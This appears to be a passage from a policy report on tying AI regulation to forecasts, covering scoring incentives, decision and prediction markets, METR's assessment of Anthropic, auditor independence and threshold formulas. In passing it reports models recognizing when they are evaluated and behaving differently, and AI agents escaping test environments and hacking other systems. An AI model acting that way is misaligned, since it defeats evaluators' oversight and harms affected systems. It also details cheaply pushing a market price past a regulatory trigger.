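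Forecasters can also change outcomes deliberately. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, give the example of an employee who predicts that a product will be late and then sabotages the work. An AI company that predicted its model would fail a test could make little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Chan warns that a developer running the tests itself might also alter the results to match its predictions.

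### Conditional questions and the need to act at random

A regulator could ask forecasters what will happen if it acts and what will happen if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions because an ordinary forecast does not show whether a policy would help. But the regulator can score only the forecast for the policy it chooses.

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people trade on what would happen under each option. The decision maker picks the option with the best forecast and cancels the trades on the others. Othman and Sandholm later showed that this can reward traders for lying. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarizes their result, even a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by leading the decision maker to choose a worse option.

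*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows the chance for solar is only one-third.

If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar trades. She earns nothing, because she did not improve the forecast for wind. If she also says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, even though it is the worse investment, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an average of 2/9 of a point.

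An AI rule could similarly let forecasters avoid being scored. Suppose a regulator asks how likely an attack is without safeguards, and requires safeguards if the answer is 30% or more. If the regulator always followed the advice, a forecaster who always says 90% would never get a bad score, because safeguards would always be in place and the forecast could not be tested, while a forecaster who says 20% would be scored every time.

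Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen, regardless of the forecasts. The decision maker then divides each score by the probability of the option it chose. For example, if a regulator follows the forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time, it multiplies the scores from the 1% of cases by 100. On average, this rewards forecasters as if both options had been tried.

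They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, students have a reason to work on all of them. Each option's chance of being chosen can be very small, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters do not need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has a chance.

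A regulator could hardly choose at random whether to restrict dangerous AI, even occasionally. If each model had a 1% chance of going unrestricted, the regulator would deliberately leave about one in every 100 models it considered dangerous without safeguards. A 0.1% chance would make this rarer, but the regulator would have to multiply forecasters' scores by 1,000, turning a $10,000 reward into $10 million. Companies restricted by lottery would probably sue. Forecasters would also have to believe that officials would release a model the officials themselves thought might cause a disaster.

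Some proposals avoid the lottery but have their own requirements. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) assumes that the decision maker has independent information of the same kind as the experts'. Chen and colleagues suggest paying one expert to recommend an action and basing the payment on how well things turn out for the decision maker. This is difficult when the outcome of concern is a rare disaster, because nearly all advice will seem to have worked.

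The problem may also be less common in practice than in theory. In simulations from *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most computer agents learned to report in much the same way whether or not the decision was random, but some learned to underreport selectively.

Capability questions also help here. A regulator can have a model tested whether or not the company has added safeguards, so it can score both high and low forecasts. If testing every model is too expensive, it can test a random sample without putting the public in any extra danger.

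### Forecasters with little at stake

Boutilier advises decision makers to use experts who have little stake in the decision or who share their interests. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. For an AI rule, this means the regulated company should not supply the number that triggers the rule.

Independent forecasters lack the company's information, so a regulator could require the company to hand over its test results and training plans and have an outside panel make the forecast. The company could still mislead the panel, but it would have to hide or falsify evidence rather than just state a lower probability.

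Outside forecasters can also share the industry's biases. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters' social networks and incentives overlap with those of AI companies, which can lead both to make the same mistakes.

In the model of Wüthrich and colleagues, adding forecasters reduces the possible distortion only if their combined stake in the decision grows more slowly than their number. The possible distortion depends on that combined stake divided by both the number of forecasters and the budget for rewarding accuracy. Ten forecasters with the same combined stake as one would distort the decision about a tenth as much. But if each has as large a stake as the original forecaster, the combined stake is ten times as large and the benefit disappears. Asking ten AI companies for forecasts instead of one might therefore achieve little.

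A company could try to bribe a panel of forecasters who have no stake in the outcome. Wüthrich and colleagues find that a large enough budget for rewarding accuracy can make bribery unprofitable, because the company has to pay forecasters more than they lose by lying. When forecasters have a stake of their own, no finite budget completely removes the distortion in their answers.

Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder for forecasters to know which false forecast would get the result they want. Boutilier finds that this reduces the incentive to misreport but does not eliminate it. A threshold would also be hard to keep secret if companies had to know what the law required of them.

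### Compensation and penalties for concealment

A regulator that has to rely on a company's own forecast can try to cancel out the company's stake in the decision. Boutilier proves that forecasters will be honest if they receive a proper score minus whatever they gain from the decision. In the example at the start, the regulator would pay the company K whenever the rule took effect. The company would then have no reason to report 49%, even if S were small.

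This works only if the regulator knows K. If the regulator could estimate K to within 10%, the S needed to prevent a report of 49% would fall from 83·K to about 8·K. But companies would have an incentive to overstate their costs, and if the payment were too high, they would profit by exaggerating the danger. Taxpayers might also object to paying companies to make their own products safe.

Fining companies for proven lies is cheaper than raising S, because honest companies would pay no fines, whereas a large S makes them pay for ordinary uncertainty. If a company that lies has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine of more than 10·K is enough to deter it, even without scoring.

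It is hard to prove what a company believed. A false test result is easy to prove if the original exists, but a forecast of 49% is an opinion. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that the company used 60% for its own planning. If such documents could be used as evidence, companies might stop writing these forecasts down, or write down lower ones.

Abaluck's proposal largely avoids the problem of shaded forecasts, because AI evaluators make the forecast from the company's files and the penalties apply to hiding information. Companies would have little reason to state a false probability, but a strong reason to keep damaging evidence out of the files.

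### Graded triggers

A company gains so much by reporting 49% because its duties change all at once at 50%. A regulator could instead make the burden rise gradually with the forecast, from nothing at 0% to K at 100%. The company would then do best by reporting:

r = q − K/(2S)

If S is 10·K, the company shades its forecast down by five percentage points. For example, if it believes the probability is 60%, it reports 55% and bears 55% of the full burden instead of 60%. With the same S and an all-or-nothing trigger at 50%, a company that believes the probability is anywhere between 50% and about 82% would report just under 50% and bear no burden.

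A steeper rule causes more distortion. If the whole increase happens between 25% and 75%, the slope doubles and so does the shading, to ten points. Each point also changes the burden twice as much, so the company avoids 20% of K instead of 5%. Wüthrich and colleagues derive the same pattern for rules of this type and find that the distortion grows with the square of the slope. They propose concentrating the rewards for accuracy where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast.

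Few laws could adjust duties continuously, but a regulator could divide them into steps, such as extra testing, then limits on access, then stronger security. If S is 10·K and there are five equal steps 20 points apart, a company would shade its forecast only if its belief was within about 14 points above a step, compared with 32 points above a single threshold.

A flatter, more graded rule responds less to shaded forecasts, but it also responds less to honest ones. Some measures are hard to apply in part. A half-secured model may be almost as easy to steal as an unsecured one, and a company can't partly release a model's weights to the public.

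### Prediction markets, manipulation and insiders

A prediction market could replace the named panel, with the market price serving as the forecast. Traders lose money if they are wrong, and those who spot a mistake can profit by correcting it. Oesterheld and colleagues also find in their model that when every trader is small, market forecasts are close to honest even if they influence events. A small trader has little effect on the price and so little reason to try to change the outcome through it.

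A company facing an expensive rule might be a large trader. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long the effects of manipulation last in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where traders could donate their winnings to charity. In each market, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone.

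Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly within the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with a matching market on another platform, were harder to manipulate. A second experiment in markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results.

This is worrying for a trigger because a manipulator may only need to move the price slightly. A five-point increase takes a price from 27% to 32%, past the 30% threshold in version 3. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest their changes may have lasted because they were small enough that the prices still looked plausible.

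Pushing the price can also be cheap. Manifold used an automated dealer that kept the number of "yes" shares it held multiplied by the number of "no" shares constant at each trade. The price was the number of "no" shares divided by the total. If the dealer holds 1,644 "yes" shares and 608 "no" shares, the price is 27%, and spending $78 on "yes" shares raises it to 32%. If 27% was correct, the manipulator loses less than $7 on average. In a market 1,000 times as large, the average loss would be less than $7,000, far below a K of $10 million.

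Other traders would push the price back, so holding it at 32% could cost much more. A regulator could make manipulation even harder by averaging prices over several months and platforms, and paying to attract more traders. But averaging would delay the response to real news.

Employees of AI companies have a different advantage, because they may know the answer. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, June 2026) reported that US authorities had charged a Google employee with insider trading, alleging that he had used company data to win more than $1 million on Polymarket, a large prediction market. An employee who had seen an unreleased model's test results could do the same in a market on that model's capabilities.

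Trading platforms are trying to stop this (ABC News, *'Survival is at stake'*, 2026; Hong, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*, 2026). Tarek Mansour, chief executive of Polymarket's competitor Kalshi, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026). Transparency may help catch people afterwards, but a false price could already have triggered a rule.

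Insider trading can help a regulator by moving the price closer to the truth. If platforms keep employees out, the market loses some of the information that made company forecasts attractive. If they let employees trade, outsiders may leave because they expect to lose, which would make the market easier to manipulate. Employees may also be able to influence the result. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) warns that markets can distort the incentives of people who have this power. For example, an engineer who had bet against a model passing a test by June could delay the work until July.

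The internal markets that Abaluck suggests would keep the information inside the company, but the traders would still have a stake in the rule. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of the company's shares and expects the rule to lower their value by 2%. She would lose $100,000 if the rule took effect, so a few thousand dollars of trading money would give her little reason to push the prediction market's price up to the threshold.

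## Checking whether a predicted capability has arrived

A regulator can score a forecast only after somebody has established what happened. With AI, this step has already gone wrong more than once. OpenAI abolished a risk rating while forecasters were waiting to see whether it would rise, and models have become too capable for some of the tests meant to measure them.

### Ratings that disappear and tests that run out

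One question in AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the policy it used to assign these ratings, and Epoch AI reports that the question resolved inconclusively.

The missing answer affects the forecasters' record. Their average Brier score on the other three questions about OpenAI's ratings was 0.258. If OpenAI had kept the category, the average over all four would have been 0.283 with a raised rating and 0.233 with the rating left at medium. The second score is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. A company could affect a longer record in the same way. If the question had named a fallback in advance, such as an independent test of persuasion, it could still have been resolved.

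A test can also remain available but become too imprecise to be informative. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at around 12 hours, but Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 13 months. The measurement therefore could not show whether the true figure was below, within or above the roughly 15 to 40 hours Cotra had predicted for the end of the year.

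The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks that the model could never solve. Only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, how long many of the long tasks would take a person.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

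METR has since built a harder set of tasks, on which the best public models reach 27 hours. But Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are still getting harder to measure. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score because the results depend more on judgment.

The test for a pre-registered prediction has to remain usable until the deadline. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, so a one-year question about them needs tasks that can measure a horizon ten times as long as today's longest. Saturation is less of a problem for a fixed pass mark, such as the one in version 2 of the rule on biological weapons, because a model that gets every task right has clearly passed, even if nobody can tell by how much.

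### Companies that classify their own models

A company often decides for itself whether its model has reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not confirmed that the model had reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Eight weeks later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, also without definitive evidence.

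Both companies therefore acted as a precaution. That was probably right for a safety policy, since proof might have taken months, but it makes predictions hard to resolve well. The question in the AI Digest survey was whether OpenAI's rating would rise, so the answer was yes. If the question had been whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, it would have had no answer. Epoch AI thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the standard for a High rating, while the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit on its main outcome.

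A forecaster who gave the rating a 30% chance of rising got a poor score partly for misjudging how cautious OpenAI would be. A regulator could separate the company's caution from the model's capability by asking one question about whether the company will apply the safeguards by a certain date and another about whether an independent trial will find that the model helps novices.

A company can also reach the right answer on weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how people used the model, with coarse answer options, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because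 of its own tests and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

### Tests that miss abilities or exaggerate their usefulness

A model may fail a test only because the testers did not try hard enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33% to 62.2% depending on the software around the model, so a prediction that it would solve at least half the problems could be judged true or false.

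Sometimes nobody tests the strongest model. The survey's question about RE-Bench was resolved using Gemini 3 Pro's score, but Epoch AI says that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. If so, the median forecast, which looked almost exactly right, was too low.

Passing a test shows that a model has the capability, provided the testers have ruled out cheating and luck, but a model that fails may still have it, because different tools or a larger budget might bring it out. A prediction should therefore specify the minimum effort, such as the computing budget and the number of agents to try, that testers must make before declaring that a capability has not arrived. Models may also recognize tests and behave differently in them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports increased signs that the model recognized when it was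 being evaluated.

Other tests make AI look more useful than it is. The tasks behind METR's time horizons are cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic measure of success. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the overall quality of the work, not only what a program could check. A 50% success rate is also too low for many unsupervised jobs. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would require many more very short tasks.

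Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper but unreliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. They misjudged its effect by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR (2026). METR still considers surveys useful alongside other evidence.

Randomized trials are more reliable, but they have become harder to run as AI has improved. When METR ran a new study in late 2025, some programmers held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) quotes one who avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less helpful than it is, whereas the survey may make it look more helpful than it is.

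### Models that never leave the company

The best model in the world may be one that its developer has not released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. But on a broader index of benchmark scores, it was only about a month of progress ahead.

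Leaving out unreleased models can change conclusions about the pace of progress. Based on public models alone, one could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise followed their old trend. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

A prediction has to specify whether it covers any model that exists or only those on sale. Outsiders can check predictions about models on sale much more easily, but a model that helps build its successor can matter long before anyone outside the company uses it. Checking a prediction that covers every model requires giving somebody access to the company's records.

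### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got such access in 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was at the company from August 12 to October 29, did roughly the work of 2.5 full-time employees, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

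The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records and staff to learn what those models could do. It could place them on a timeline with public models by using the date each became available to most employees.

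METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

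When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

After also considering the unpublished evidence, most of the team estimated the rate for well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

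METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, mainly by helping people with their research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of this.

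In informal Slack polls, by contrast, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments much faster still has to wait for the training runs, and many of the experiments may produce nothing useful.

Even with all this access, METR could not have given a firm answer on whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, because its central estimate is almost exactly a doubling. The answer also depends on how much of the speed-up must come from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. On these estimates, a prediction that AI alone would double the pace would be wrong, but Anthropic's own threshold requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

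A regulator could settle such a question by declaring in advance that METR's published central estimate would count. This would give a definite result, but forecasters would then partly be predicting METR's judgment.

### What Anthropic removed, and what it had said in August

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

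Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other AI developers move faster, is serious because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal, as METR acknowledged.

In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

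In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A forecaster scored on the public report would have seen a clear "no", while the private report had shown roughly even odds.

Outsiders still cannot check METR's answer. On November 27, a UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

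### Who should decide

Whoever judges whether a predicted capability has arrived needs access to the evidence and as little stake as possible in the answer, but none of the obvious candidates meets both requirements.

| Judge | What it can see | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything, including unreleased models | Pays for the safeguards, and may gain from looking safe or looking advanced |
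| A paid auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Depends on the company for fees and future work |
| A government institute | What companies volunteer or the law lets it demand | May want to protect a national industry or defend its own rules |
| A standing panel | Public results, plus anything a company or regulator hands over | Members may have ties to companies or may have forecast the same question |

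US policy currently favors outside auditors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on January 31, 2027.

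Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Evaluators can lack independence for reasons other than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

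The November assessment gives reasons both to doubt and to trust METR's independence from Anthropic. One member of METR's team had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. It criticized them anyway, and it questioned how Anthropic's August report had described the acceleration, which mattered to the company's safety policy. However, METR cannot make Anthropic release the evidence.

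In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Pre-registered predictions would help with the first problem by giving the auditor a specific claim to check, but not with the second, because even a precise prediction is of little use if the test it refers to is untrustworthy.

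A standing panel is better suited to settling disputes about wording than to measuring anything itself. It could decide, for example, whether a test that replaced an abandoned benchmark was similar enough to count. Its members should not have forecast the question they are judging, and they would need someone else to obtain the company's data.

Governments can compel companies to provide evidence, if the law allows it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company that refused the Commission would therefore risk much more than Anthropic did when it refused the House of Commons committee.

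But a government with legal powers still needs people who can interpret what it finds. METR already provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, so a government's judgment may not be fully independent of the evaluators that companies use.

The EU's powers over models inside a company are also in dispute. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission might be able to inspect the model a company sells but not a stronger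 one still in testing. If a European forecast trigger depended on the stronger model, regulators would then have to rely on the company, or on an evaluator it chose to admit, to tell them whether the prediction had come true.

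## Choosing the probability at which a rule acts

The 30% in version 3 of the rule on biological weapons was a placeholder. To choose the actual probability, a regulator has to compare the cost of the safeguards with the harm they would prevent. Weather forecasters have studied the simplest form of this problem since the 1960s, and aid agencies, central banks and finance ministries have tied decisions to forecasts.

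### The basic formula

Let p be the probability of a harmful event, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of acting, and r the share of the loss that acting averts. A government that does nothing expects to lose p·L. A government that acts pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. Acting is cheaper on average when:

p·r·L > C

A rule should act when the probability of the bad outcome is above C/(r·L), where C is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, and r is the share of the loss that the precaution averts. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives a weather example in which the precaution averts the whole loss, so r is 1. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, people should take it whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

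In version 3, the event is that a model passes the test, and the loss is the extra risk of an epidemic once such a model exists. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimated that the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. If an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this increase adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, L is at least $12 billion a year.

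The same experts' forecasts suggest that r is about 0.9. In their influenza scenario, safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. If the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, the threshold is 1/(0.9 × 12), or 9.3%. A threshold of 30% would be right if the safeguards cost about $3.2 billion a year.

| Yearly cost of safeguards | Threshold if they avert 90% of the loss | If they avert 50% | If they avert 10% |
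|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.9% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| $1 billion | 9.3% | 17% | 83% |
| $3 billion | 28% | 50% | Never worth it |

The 90% figure is probably too high for a rule that covers only AI companies in one country. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a package that included screening synthetic DNA orders across major economies and keeping model weights private. If an attacker could download an equally capable model from abroad, the safeguards might avert only 10% of the loss. Keeping weights private would also add to C, because researchers and businesses would lose the use of open models.

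L is just as uncertain. Parry and colleagues asked about a test much closer to the one in version 2, and their forecasters expected a strong result to raise the risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If those outbreaks are equally deadly, the increase amounts to 400 expected deaths a year instead of 1,200, and the threshold rises from 9.3% to 28%. But if a typical epidemic of this kind killed a million people, every threshold in the table would fall by a factor of ten. A regulator could easily spend years improving its forecasts of p and still have far less certain estimates of L and r.

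### False alarms and misses

A low threshold produces many false alarms even when the forecast probabilities are accurate. Roulston and Smith apply the formula to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. An alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, while a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

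Roulston and Smith then suppose that people respond less often when warnings are less reliable. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so 10% respond when the threshold is 10%. If the precaution is very cheap and every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold rises to 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's severe weather service used for its early warnings. Raising the threshold helps much less when high forecast probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, cutting average costs by less than 5%.

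After a few false alarms, AI companies would still have to obey the law, but legislators could repeal it. False alarms can also cost money directly. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) includes a separate cost for acting in vain, such as damage to an agency's reputation or the expense of returning supplies to a warehouse. If each false alarm cost another $1 billion, the 9.3% threshold would rise to 17%.

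Misses matter more to people who want above all to avoid a catastrophe. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 100,000 lives as equivalent to losing 1,000 for certain, and many people would pay extra to avoid the first. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows how this changes the best threshold. In its example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the system gives false alarms on about 8% of safe days and catches just under half of the hazards. To limit losses in especially bad months, the user should accept false alarms on 23% of safe days in order to catch about three-quarters of the hazards.

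Stephenson also shows why forecasting disasters directly is hard. If a disaster happens in 0.3% of years and protection costs a tenth of the loss, even a system that warned of every disaster would be worth using only if it gave false alarms in fewer than 2.7% of the other years. If the event instead had a 10% chance each year, any forecasting skill would beat never acting. This is another reason to tie rules to capabilities, which arrive much more often than disasters.

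### Lead time and cheaper first steps

The basic formula compares acting now with never acting. But a regulator can also wait until a model passes the test, as in version 2, so the forecast is useful only because it gives the company a head start.

Suppose that the safeguards take nine months to build and cost $1 billion. If the government waits and a model then passes the test, the public is exposed for nine months, which means 900 expected deaths. At $10 million each and with r at 0.9, early action would avert $8.1 billion of this loss. The company would have to pay for the safeguards in either case, so acting early wastes the $1 billion only if no model passes. Early action is worthwhile when:

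p × 8.1 > (1 − p) × 1

This gives a threshold of 11%. If the safeguards took only one month to build, early action would avert $0.9 billion and the threshold would be 53%. A forecast trigger is therefore most useful for safeguards that take a long time to build. The calculation assumes at least nine months' warning, so the panel has to forecast further ahead than that.

Cheap preparation justifies a lower threshold. For example, a company might spend $50 million on designs and staff so that it could finish the safeguards sooner. If this averted a tenth of the $12 billion loss, it would be worth doing once the probability reached 4.2%. The UK's flood warnings similarly had several thresholds, with an "advisory" when the chance of extreme rainfall reached 10%, an "early" warning at 20% and an "imminent" one at 40%. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose matching each level to actions that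 people can finish in time and would not greatly regret if the flood never came.

### Different levels for starting and stopping

If a rule has a single threshold of 30%, a forecast that moves between 28% and 32% would repeatedly switch it on and off. A regulator can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for switching the rule off than for switching it on.

The formula explains the gap. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion to build and $500 million a year to run. The first year then costs $1.5 billion, so the threshold for starting the duty is 14%. Once the safeguards exist, ending the duty saves only the running cost, so the regulator should keep it until the forecast falls below 4.6%. If the safeguards will be useful for several years, spreading the building cost over those years lowers the starting threshold, but it remains above the stopping one.

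Health authorities also use different tests for the start and end of an emergency. According to Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan's *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (2025), one laboratory-confirmed case is enough to declare an Ebola outbreak, but the outbreak typically ends only after 42 days without a new linked case. Abaluck's plan has a similar waiting period before a pause can end.

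### Correcting a forecast for known bias

If forecasters usually underestimate AI, a regulator could adjust their probabilities before comparing them with the threshold, for example by multiplying the odds. A forecast of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the forecasters' record suggests that the odds should be three times as high, they become 3 to 9, or 25%. A rule with a threshold of 25% would then take effect when the forecasters said 10%.

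The correction is difficult to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all happened. Those four results alone would justify any increase, including raising every forecast to 100%. To find the right correction, the regulator also needs to know how often events with similar forecasts did not happen.

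The correction may also be wrong for the capability in question. The same tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A correction based on benchmark scores would have made the second error worse. Forecasters who know their record may also raise their own forecasts, and the regulator would then correct the same bias twice.

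### Which thresholds would have given a warning

Two events in July 2025 allow a simple back-test of whether a rule would have fired if it had existed at the time. They are AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and OpenAI's decision to treat a model as High risk for biological weapons. The table shows which thresholds the published forecasts would have reached.

| Forecast | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
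|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters (2.3%) | Fires | – | – | – | – |
| Olympiad gold, experts (8.6%) | Fires | Fires | – | – | – |
| High biological risk, AI Digest survey (30%) | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires | – |

To fire before the olympiad result, a trigger would have needed a threshold below 9% if it used the experts' forecast, or below 3% if it used the superforecasters'. It would then have fired by October 2022, almost three years before the result. A mathematics contest is not itself a safety concern, but a regulator might have used the result as a sign of general reasoning ability.

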